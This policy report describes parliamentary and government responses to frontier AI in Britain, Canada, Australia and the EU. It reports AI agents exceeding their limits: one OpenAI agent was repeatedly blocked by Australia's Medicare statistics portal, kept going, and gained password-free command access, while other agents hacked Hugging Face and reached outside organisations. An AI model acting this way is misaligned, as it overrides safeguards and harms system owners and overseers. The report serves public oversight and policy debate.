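Byrne's committee took up AI safety after studying AI in the workplace. On 8 July it questioned three ministers, including Narayan, according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). On 16 September Byrne wrote to Narayan to ask about the government's approach to regulating AI. Narayan replied within a week, but with no change of policy. He did not commit to a particular approach, and mostly referred the committee to an article he had written for *The Times*, enclosing a copy.

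The day before that reply, the committee published its invitations to the developers, which included some of the questions it might ask. One was whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, or whether the law should require tests before release. Others were whether the developers would accept a duty to report serious incidents, such as a model deceiving people or getting round its safeguards, and what would stop competition from lowering everyone's standards.

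The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard three panels on 13 October, each scheduled for an hour, according to its meeting notice, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The first consisted of critics with inside knowledge, including former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Those listed included Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, previously AISI's chief scientist. One former OpenAI researcher called the risks that AI firms were taking "catastrophically high", according to Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*. The researcher also told MPs that an Anthropic employee saw a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity. A court would give little weight to one person's guess reported secondhand, but MPs could use it to decide what to ask next.

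The committee put the first panel's evidence directly to the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta sent heads of policy, and Google DeepMind sent a senior director. People in these roles can state a company's position with authority, but they do not train the models or decide when to release them. The four witnesses shared an hour, so none would have had to speak for much more than fifteen minutes. Anthropic's witness, Lord Booth-Smith, attended even though a Commons committee could not order him to, because he is a member of the House of Lords.

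AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, appeared last, with senior officials from the Cabinet Office and the business department. Byrne said afterwards that he had heard "disarray among the tech giants" over what the rules should be, and that officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act. Byrne was hardly neutral, since he was launching an inquiry that day. But the officials' admission was useful to anyone lobbying for a law, because it meant ministers had not yet decided against one. Later that month the government tabled a clause on inspecting AI companies. The hearing may have sped this up, though ministers had other reasons for the clause.

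### Ten gaps in British law

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in how Britain deals with frontier AI. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and how much risk the country will accept, so a regulator would have no standard to apply.

Several other gaps concern what the state can find out. AISI has no legal right to see a model before release, developers' safety claims don't have to be independently verified, and companies have no general duty to report incidents. Employees who want to warn the public lack adequate protection. Developers can also release a model without producing evidence that it is safe, and the committee found too few controls on how companies train models, contain them and use them internally. This last gap is the hardest for the UK to fill, because no British customer is involved at that stage.

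The remaining gaps are that no public body has a general power to restrict or halt a dangerous model, and that people who suffer harm have inadequate routes to compensation. The committee also wants stronger safeguards before developers release a model's weights, because release is irreversible.

A power to halt a model would go further than Sobel's shutdown clause, which was only for catastrophes. AISI is the obvious candidate to hold this power because it has the experts. But its work has depended on the companies' goodwill and on attracting talented people, and the committee wants to protect both. Developers would probably be more guarded with an institute that could take their product off the market. This is a good reason to give the power to a separate regulator that can draw on AISI's findings, though the two bodies would then compete for the same few specialists.

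The committee doubts that any single law would be enough. It suggests combining five approaches: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The convention is meant for the many developers the committee describes as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach".

Members were careful to present all this as good for the economy. They quoted estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output, and argued that Britain will get these gains only if people trust the technology. People often use products they don't trust, but ministers who worry about growth may still find this argument more persuasive than a warning about extinction. The two-month deadline for a reply is 18 January 2027.

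### Harms that have already happened

The Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a law two months earlier, for different reasons. Its report of 14 September is mostly about people whom AI has already harmed. Abusers use it to make sexual images of women and girls. Prisons profile inmates in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, employers let software flag workers for discipline without good cause, and cameras scan faces in public places without consent. The people affected often do not know that AI was involved, and even the organisation using the system may be unable to explain the result.

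The committee's most important finding is that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Suppose a council buys a tool that ranks benefit claims for investigation, and the tool ranks claims from one ethnic group unfairly high. A claimant's complaint is against the council, which did not train the model and may have no way of examining it. The developer could have found the fault most easily, but its contract may leave the council liable. The committee wants the law to place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

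The human rights report asks for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties. Its 20 recommendations include a duty on developers to check for risks and a ban on systems claimed to read people's emotions, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The two committees overlap on liability and digital rights. However, a minister could satisfy much of the human rights report with a law that covered facial recognition and employment software but not frontier models in training.

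Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, introduced his bill to ban superintelligence the day before members approved the report, but the report concentrates on prisoners and workers. A chair needs the support of colleagues from other parties and, on this committee, from the Lords, which makes a report harder for a government to dismiss as one MP's enthusiasm.

Ministers' two months ended on 14 November, and at the start of December they still had not committed themselves to the bill.

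### A letter to the minister

Committees can also act without an inquiry. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, sent Narayan a letter, which the House of Commons published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She raised one of the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. She asked what companies had to report after such an incident, how confident ministers were in developers' own testing, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

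Onwurah also raised the case of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. He had taken a global lobbying job at Anthropic and planned to remain ARIA's chair. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked who had assessed it and how ARIA would keep commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

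She asked for a reply within two weeks and said she would publish it. Narayan's statement to the Commons came three days after her letter, too soon for the letter to have produced the programmes he announced. But ministers know that a committee chair will publish both the question and the answer, so it is awkward for them not to reply. A constituent who writes to the same minister lacks this advantage, and may do better to suggest a question to a committee member.

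### The prime minister before the chairs

The chairs of the select committees form the Liaison Committee, the only committee that regularly questions the prime minister. Burnham appeared before it on 30 November. A cyber-attack had forced services at the work and pensions department offline the week before, and he said there were signs that AI had helped the attackers. Byrne asked him about AI-assisted attacks and about companies using AI to improve AI without human involvement.

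Burnham answered by reading from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before, and his office published all four pages that afternoon. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, write that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (quoted in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). They also found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). To show how far automation has gone, they cite OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares (Faisal, *UK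 Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026).

The prime minister then set out four principles for an international agreement:

- **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency.** Developers disclose what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification.** Outside experts check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside the companies.
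- **AI for good.** Developers concentrate on beneficial uses and keep their models away from bad actors.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) added that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami, and that Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The committee could be the most useful of these plans to people who want a law, since any future AI bill would probably need its approval.

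Government policy changed that day, but the MPs may not have caused the change. Byrne wrote that his committee's report had set out many of the principles Burnham adopted, and the two are similar, particularly on reporting incidents and independent checks. Burnham credited AISI, other leaders and people at the AI companies, some of whom had told him that governments needed to intervene. He had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, and his office had its announcement ready. The committee chairs seem mainly to have given him an occasion to announce it. That has some value, because a prime minister due before the Liaison Committee has to decide what to say by then.

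The principles are also much weaker than the business committee's proposals. Byrne's colleagues want legal powers over developers, including a power to halt a model, whereas Burnham asked the companies to be open and offered them AISI's help with testing. When Byrne objected that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence, and asked whether the companies would accept the principles, Burnham described his talks with them. The only legal change his office announced was an amendment to the cyber security bill that commits ministers to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services. Within a week, Reynolds argued on the BBC against a British law on frontier AI.

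### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In Canada, ministers won concessions from OpenAI after a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the town's secondary school. Ten days later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account the previous June because of messages about gun violence. Some employees had wanted to tell the police, but the company decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan, and told nobody until after the shooting.

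Evan Solomon, the AI minister, called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, where he and other ministers met them on 24 February. The ministers asked why the company had not reported the killer's account to the police and what it would now do differently. Solomon said afterwards that he was disappointed that OpenAI had brought no substantial new safety measures. Two days later the company wrote to him with new measures. It had loosened its rules for referring users to the police, and it promised Canadian police a direct point of contact. It conceded that it would have reported the account under the new rules, and disclosed that the killer had opened a second account after the first was banned. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter.

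Solomon had no more legal power than Byrne to make OpenAI come. But ministers can propose legislation, eight people were dead, and OpenAI could meet the main request by changing an internal rule. It would have been much harder for the company to agree to stop training a model. OpenAI could also change the new referral rule again. Bill C-34 followed in June.

Canadian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses but have difficulty enforcing a summons outside the country. In 2019 the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons summoned Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, and neither came. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have sued OpenAI, some of them in California, where a judge can order the company to hand over its records.

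## Australia, from a breached Medicare portal to a planned regulator

On 24 September 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a website that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Within seven weeks he responded by announcing plans for a law and a regulator for frontier AI developers. He had already promised AI legislation in July, before his ministers knew about the breach, so the breach alone does not explain the plans.

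### Guardrails proposed, then shelved

Labor, the governing party, had already changed course twice. In September 2024 the Minister for Industry and Science (2024), then Ed Husic, gave the public four weeks to comment on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Late that year a Senate committee also called for a dedicated law on high-risk uses, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. Husic lost his post after the 2025 election. On 2 December 2025 his successor, Tim Ayres, published a National AI Plan that put the ten guardrails on hold. This gave business what it wanted, according to Johnson (2025) in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*. The Australian Government (2026) answered the Senate committee only in April 2026, and it still treated existing laws as the foundation for dealing with AI.

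Albanese announced the second change on 15 July 2026, in a speech at the University of Sydney. He said that a new Office of AI in his department would draft national standards, and that he expected to bring a bill to Parliament in early 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* quotes his warning against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". He still wanted those foreign companies to invest. The accompanying release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, *AI in Australia's interests*, described the standards as building on what the government already expected of data centres.

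Critics faulted the July plan for opposite reasons. David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, told SBS that the office would have no statutory powers and amounted to "a single door in his office". The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, expected "more bureaucracy" and slower adoption of AI. Lizzie O'Shea, who chairs the campaign group Digital Rights Watch, supported the plan but feared that fast approvals for data centres would raise the price of power and water and deepen public mistrust.

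In August Parliament also created a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with members from both houses. In a statement on 20 August, *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026), three opposition politicians called the committee the opposition's initiative and welcomed the government's support. The statement came at least eight days after OpenAI learned of the breach. The committee's terms of reference cover national security, living standards and whether existing laws are adequate, according to the law firm Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook*.

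### Who knew, and when

The agent ran on an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of a public product. OpenAI's researchers had asked it to look into spending on medicine. After failing to get unpublished data from a government health statistics agency, it tried the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia. The portal blocked it repeatedly, but the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", Prime Minister Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026). Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read internal program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records.

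OpenAI found the incident while reviewing old runs, after learning that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the message the next afternoon, and on 15 September they confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, heard at the end of that week, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

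| Period (Australian dates) | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Also Services Australia, then the Signals Directorate and the minister |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | Also the prime minister's office |

OpenAI kept the breach to itself for at least four weeks, and the government took another two weeks to tell the public. Part of the government's delay was reasonable, because officials had to check whether the report was true. But their messages also show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

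Many of these details come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Gallagher tabled in Parliament on 23 November, after a request from Fatima Payman, a senator who left Labor in 2024. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the messages as a timeline. The government published the recommendations of its own review of the incident but not the findings, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny.

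### Two committees and an absent chief executive

When Albanese disclosed the breach, he also set up a taskforce to review it, referred it to the joint committee and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed a crime. A different committee, which is running a Senate inquiry into the effects of AI and data centres on communities, water and energy, acted first. Within three days its chair, Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young, asked Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to appear in Canberra on 1 October.

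The inquiry invited the two men to appear. Hanson-Young's spokesperson described only "written requests", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026), although The News International's *Australia summons OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs after rogue AI agent breach* (2026) reported that the inquiry had "formally summoned" them. The Australian Parliament can fine or imprison people for contempt, but it can't do this to the two men while they stay in California.

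The two inquiries also had different political origins. Labor has no majority in the Senate, so other parties there can start an inquiry that ministers dislike. A joint committee also needs the agreement of the House of Representatives, which Labor controls. The opposition therefore needed the government's consent for the joint committee it had proposed. The committee has a Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and a Liberal deputy chair, Senator Jonno Duniam.

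OpenAI apologised to the joint committee in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to attend and sent Jason Kwon, his chief strategy officer. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) called the hearing the company's first chance to show contrition in public, so OpenAI had presumably not appeared before Hanson-Young the previous week. Kwon was at least more senior than the head of policy whom OpenAI sent to British MPs a week later.

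Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts, and had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". It would now notify victims at once, was checking its agents' runs back to November 2025, and had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online in ways it should not. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had reached data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, that the company had warned more than 100 organisations around the world, and that the review was costing it over US$500,000 a day. Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

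Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had looked for similar cases on Australian government systems and found none, and that it would have reported one "within a matter of days or sooner". Both companies told the committee that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting. This was a small concession, since OpenAI had just promised to do much the same voluntarily, but either company would now find it awkward to lobby against a reporting requirement.

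Andrew Hastie, an opposition MP, invited Kwon to give a 60-second "elevator pitch" for AI to Australian parents and workers. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote the next day that it was disappointing the committee had not asked Kwon harder questions. Brookes (2026) reported in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* that when Walsh himself testified on 21 October, Duniam demanded to know why he had not supplied any. Duniam was plainly annoyed, but his point was fair, and other outside experts could take it as an invitation to suggest questions.

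### A letter with the prime minister's notes on it

On the night of 12 October, before its final report, the committee sent Albanese more than six pages of early advice. It proposed that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Companies that wanted to train models in Australia would have to give security agencies early access to new ones. The committee also asked for payment for creators whose work trains AI, a continuing parliamentary inquiry into AI, and an immediate review of how the government protects its data.

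David Pocock, an independent senator, then complained that an adviser in the prime minister's office had vetted the recommendations. AAP's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026), a news agency report, confirms that a marked-up copy existed. A senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages. Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was working independently.

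Governments often see advice in draft, and the notes do not show that the adviser changed anything important, but they make the committee's influence harder to measure. If the November plan resembles the letter, Albanese may have taken the committee's advice, or the committee may have recommended what his staff had indicated he could accept.

### A regulator without a law

On 10 November Albanese announced that his AI bill would set safety and security standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia, and create a regulator to enforce them. The companies would have to:

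- maintain security controls throughout a model's development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- publish their safety plans;
- tell the government quickly about incidents, including "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

The regulator could impose large fines, but the government has not said how large (McGuirk (2026), *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said Australia's AI Safety Institute would do the independent testing (Stanciuc (2026), *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). The plan Albanese announced would go well beyond what British ministers have accepted, but it did not include a power to halt a dangerous model, which Liam Byrne's committee wants for Britain.

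The reporting duty could have shortened the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach and the government did not. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when apparently nobody had noticed the breach, unless the law also required developers to monitor their agents closely as they ran. The duty to maintain security controls could include this requirement if the drafters write it that way.

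The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of its taskforce's review, though some commit it to very little. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the review asked ministers to "consider" mandatory reporting and criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules. Albanese's announcement on reporting was therefore firmer than the advice he had accepted.

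Another recommendation deals with a gap in criminal law. It remains unclear whether the breach was illegal, because hacking offences normally require a person who meant to gain access, and OpenAI says nobody there did. Bot Mutiny reported that the review suggested options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Under such a law, a company can be guilty because it took inadequate precautions, even if none of its staff intended the harm. Australia already has an offence of this kind for companies whose employees or agents bribe foreign officials.

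The joint committee published its final report two weeks later, with more than 40 recommendations. The committee supported the regulator but acknowledged that Albanese had already announced it, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It also proposed a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, to which citizens could send evidence after the present inquiry ends. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that members wanted more data centres and more training of advanced models in Australia, subject to conditions.

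None of this is law yet. The government plans to legislate in 2027, and until then OpenAI has no new legal duty to report any future breach. A regulator that can issue fines would partly answer Shoebridge's objection to the July plan, but it would also add to the bureaucracy that Taylor objected to.

### What moved the government

Albanese promised a law in July, and his government did not hear about the breach until September, so the breach cannot explain the promise. It also does not seem to have brought the bill forward, since the date was early 2027 before the disclosure and is still 2027. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, correctly reported within two days of the disclosure that the promise came first.

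The breach probably changed what the bill will contain. In July the government was talking about standards that built on its rules for data centres, and the new office had no powers of its own. By November the government was promising a regulator, fines and compulsory reports of misaligned behaviour, and the reporting requirement closely matches what had gone wrong. Albanese also said on the day the breach was disclosed that it would inform the legislation. He might have added a regulator anyway as drafting went on, but the breach gave him a good reason to do it publicly and quickly.

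The effect of press coverage is harder to separate from that of the breach. The story dominated Australian headlines for weeks, partly because Medicare is a trusted institution that almost everyone uses. But reporters did not force the first response, because Albanese announced the breach and the taskforce together. Many Australians were already wary of AI. In a JWS Research poll in August, before the disclosure, 44% saw it as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. Coverage may have made it politically harder for ministers to do nothing more after September, which would help explain why they acted again in November.

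The Senate's composition does not explain the change of policy either, because Labor has lacked a majority there since it took office in 2022, including when it shelved the guardrails. But the Senate did widen the scrutiny. It let a Greens senator call the chief executives before an inquiry, and it gave Payman and Pocock a platform to embarrass ministers. The emails came out too late to affect the regulator, but they may affect the debate on the bill.

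Australians for AI Safety (2025), an organised campaign, welcomed the new AI Safety Institute in November 2025 as an answer to calls dating back to 2023. The campaign's influence had limits, since the government put the guardrails on hold a week later, but it may have helped make safety testing a familiar idea that ministers could take up after the breach. There is little evidence that constituents' letters played a part, though private messages to members rarely leave much.

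Britain is a rough comparison. Its ministers also faced escaped AI agents that summer, but in December they were still rejecting a frontier law. That makes it more plausible that the breach of Australia's own government website mattered. But Albanese had a bill in preparation, while British ministers had spent two years postponing theirs, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the breach. Australia's law may also test Jonathan Reynolds's warning about losing access to the newest models, since its market of 27 million people is much smaller than Britain's.

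The Senate will matter most when the bill arrives. When its term began in July 2025, Labor had 29 of the 76 seats, the Coalition of Liberals and Nationals 27 and the Greens 10. A bill needs 39 votes to pass if every senator votes. Labor can pass it with either the Coalition or the Greens, so neither can block it alone, but each can offer its votes in return for amendments. Labor's own members have much less freedom to vote as they choose. Senator Fatima Payman left the party after it suspended her for voting against its line on Palestinian statehood. An Australian who wants a tougher or weaker regulator may therefore do better to write to a Greens or Coalition senator than to a Labor member of the lower house.

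## How the European Union makes and enforces AI law, and how citizens reach it

Australia is planning a regulator for frontier AI developers, and the European Union already has one. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce rules on companies that build general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and test models, and the Commission can fine companies that break the rules. But citizens have a harder time influencing the EU than a national parliament, because three institutions make its laws together and voters directly elect only one.

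### Three institutions and a closed room

The Commission, the EU's executive, has 27 members, one from each country. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose a law. Unlike members of Congress, Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) generally cannot introduce bills. They can vote to request a proposal, but the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons. The Commission can also withdraw its own proposals, as it did in 2025 with a directive it had proposed in 2022 to help people harmed by AI claim compensation. Brando Benifei, an Italian centre-left MEP who helped negotiate the AI Act, was still arguing for new liability rules in October 2026, in an interview with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

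MEPs have much more power once the Commission has proposed a law. A committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts its amendments and leads the negotiations. The other political groups appoint "shadows" to bargain with the rapporteur. The Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, works out its own version. It can normally approve a law if at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population, vote for it. Opponents can block a law if they have at least four countries with more than 35% of the population.

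Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then settle a common text in private meetings called trilogues. The Parliament and the Council vote on the result, usually without changing it. A citizen can compare the opening positions with the final law, but often won't learn who conceded what. The EU's General Court ruled in 2018 that the public should in principle be able to see the negotiators' working documents during the talks. Someone has to request them first, and the answer can take weeks.

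MEPs can reject a law without bringing down a government. Dismissing the Commission takes a separate vote with a two-thirds majority. Group leaders therefore have less to threaten their members with than British whips do, although a national party can still leave a disobedient MEP off its list at the next election.

### The fight over general-purpose models

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It would have banned a few uses and set strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. The Commission was thinking of products with a single purpose, so the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022.

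In June 2023 the Parliament adopted its version by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It added duties for developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other products are built. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, test their models throughout development and register them in an EU database. Those whose models generate text or images would also have had to summarise the copyrighted material used in training.

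France, Germany and Italy objected in November, when the trilogues were nearly over. In a joint paper they argued that developers should follow their own codes of conduct, at first without penalties for breaking them. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were promising developers, and both governments feared that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on American models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, warned that the Act could kill the company. The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, so they could have blocked the whole law with the support of any one other government, however small its country.

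The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after about 36 hours of talks over three days. It divided general-purpose models into two tiers. Every developer has to document its models and follow copyright rules, while developers of the most capable models must also address "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers. The Parliament got binding duties backed by fines. The three governments got the strictest rules limited to a smaller group of companies, lighter duties for most open models, and codes of practice that developers can use to show they comply. The Act does not require independent experts to evaluate the models, though the later code of practice expects this in most cases.

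All 27 governments endorsed the deal in February 2024, and the Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46. In a few weeks, pressure from three national governments had changed the text more than any single MEP could have, but the binding rules remained.

### What developers must do now

The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. All of these companies must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and give certain technical information to the authorities and to businesses that build on the model.

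The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it, which is ten trillion trillion. The Commission can add models below that line. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it, so officials may hear of a model while it is still in training. The developer must then:

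- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the computers it runs on, against attack.

The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail. For instance, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show another way that it obeys the Act.

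If a developer breaks the rules, the Commission can order it to reduce a risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In Britain, Ofcom can fine a social network up to 10% of turnover. But EU law already requires developers to report incidents and allows the Commission to take a model off the market, and Liam Byrne's committee found both provisions missing from British law. The EU has no licensing system, so a developer can release a model there without asking permission first.

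The AI Office has few people for this work. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, let the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. The Commission can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 specialists, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the panel can alert it to systemic risks.

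Only part of the Act applies so far.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as unfairly scoring people's behaviour | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models first offered since August 2025 | 2 August 2025 (enforceable a year later) |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or of children; machine-readable marks on the output of systems sold before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
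| Duties on general-purpose models offered before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 |

### The Digital Omnibus

The last two dates in the table are new. The Commission had planned to apply the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026, and those on products a year later. In November 2025 it proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital law. The final text postponed the first set of rules by 16 months and the second by 12. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set was due to apply (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

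There were practical reasons for a delay, since the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were many national governments. By March 2026 only eight countries had told the Commission which office would be the single contact point for their market regulators, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report on the Chinese business news site Yicai. But some supporters of the package wanted more than extra time. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who was one of the Parliament's two rapporteurs, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and "reducing red tape" (European Parliament's *AI Act*). Her Irish liberal colleague Michael McNamara described the same text as an extension of certain timelines that kept the Act's structure.

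McNamara's description fits the rules on frontier AI better. The Omnibus did not postpone them, and it strengthened the AI Office. The Office alone now oversees most AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and it can conduct inspections remotely or on site, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

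The Omnibus also shows how MEPs can add their own measures to a Commission proposal. The Grok scandal broke in January 2026, two months after the Commission had published its text. In March MEPs adopted a negotiating position that included a ban on "nudifier" apps (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament adopted position on Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026)), and by 7 May they had agreed a ban with the national governments. The ban took effect on 2 December. This was slower than in Britain, which brought an existing offence into force in four weeks, but quick for a new law covering 27 countries.

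The Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), 373 of the votes in favour came from four groups: the centre-right European People's Party, the Socialists and Democrats, the liberal Renew Europe and the Greens. The Left group cast more than half of the votes against, and three groups to the right of the People's Party mostly abstained.

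Nationality also mattered. Of the 73 French MEPs who voted, 57 abstained, whereas 66 of the 90 Germans voted in favour. Part of the difference arose because many French MEPs belonged to groups that abstained. But Grégory Allione, from President Macron's party, abstained even though 84% of his group backed the text. Anyone lobbying an MEP therefore needs to know the position of the MEP's national party as well as that of their group in the European Parliament.

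### First letters to the developers

On 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one (Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mätzler, who represents AI companies before the regulator, found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

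The AI Office then turned to the agents that had escaped that summer. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that both developers had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays that account and adds that, according to Virkkunen, the Office was asking the most advanced developers, among other things, whether they run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

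In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December, it had not fined a developer or restricted a model under these rules.

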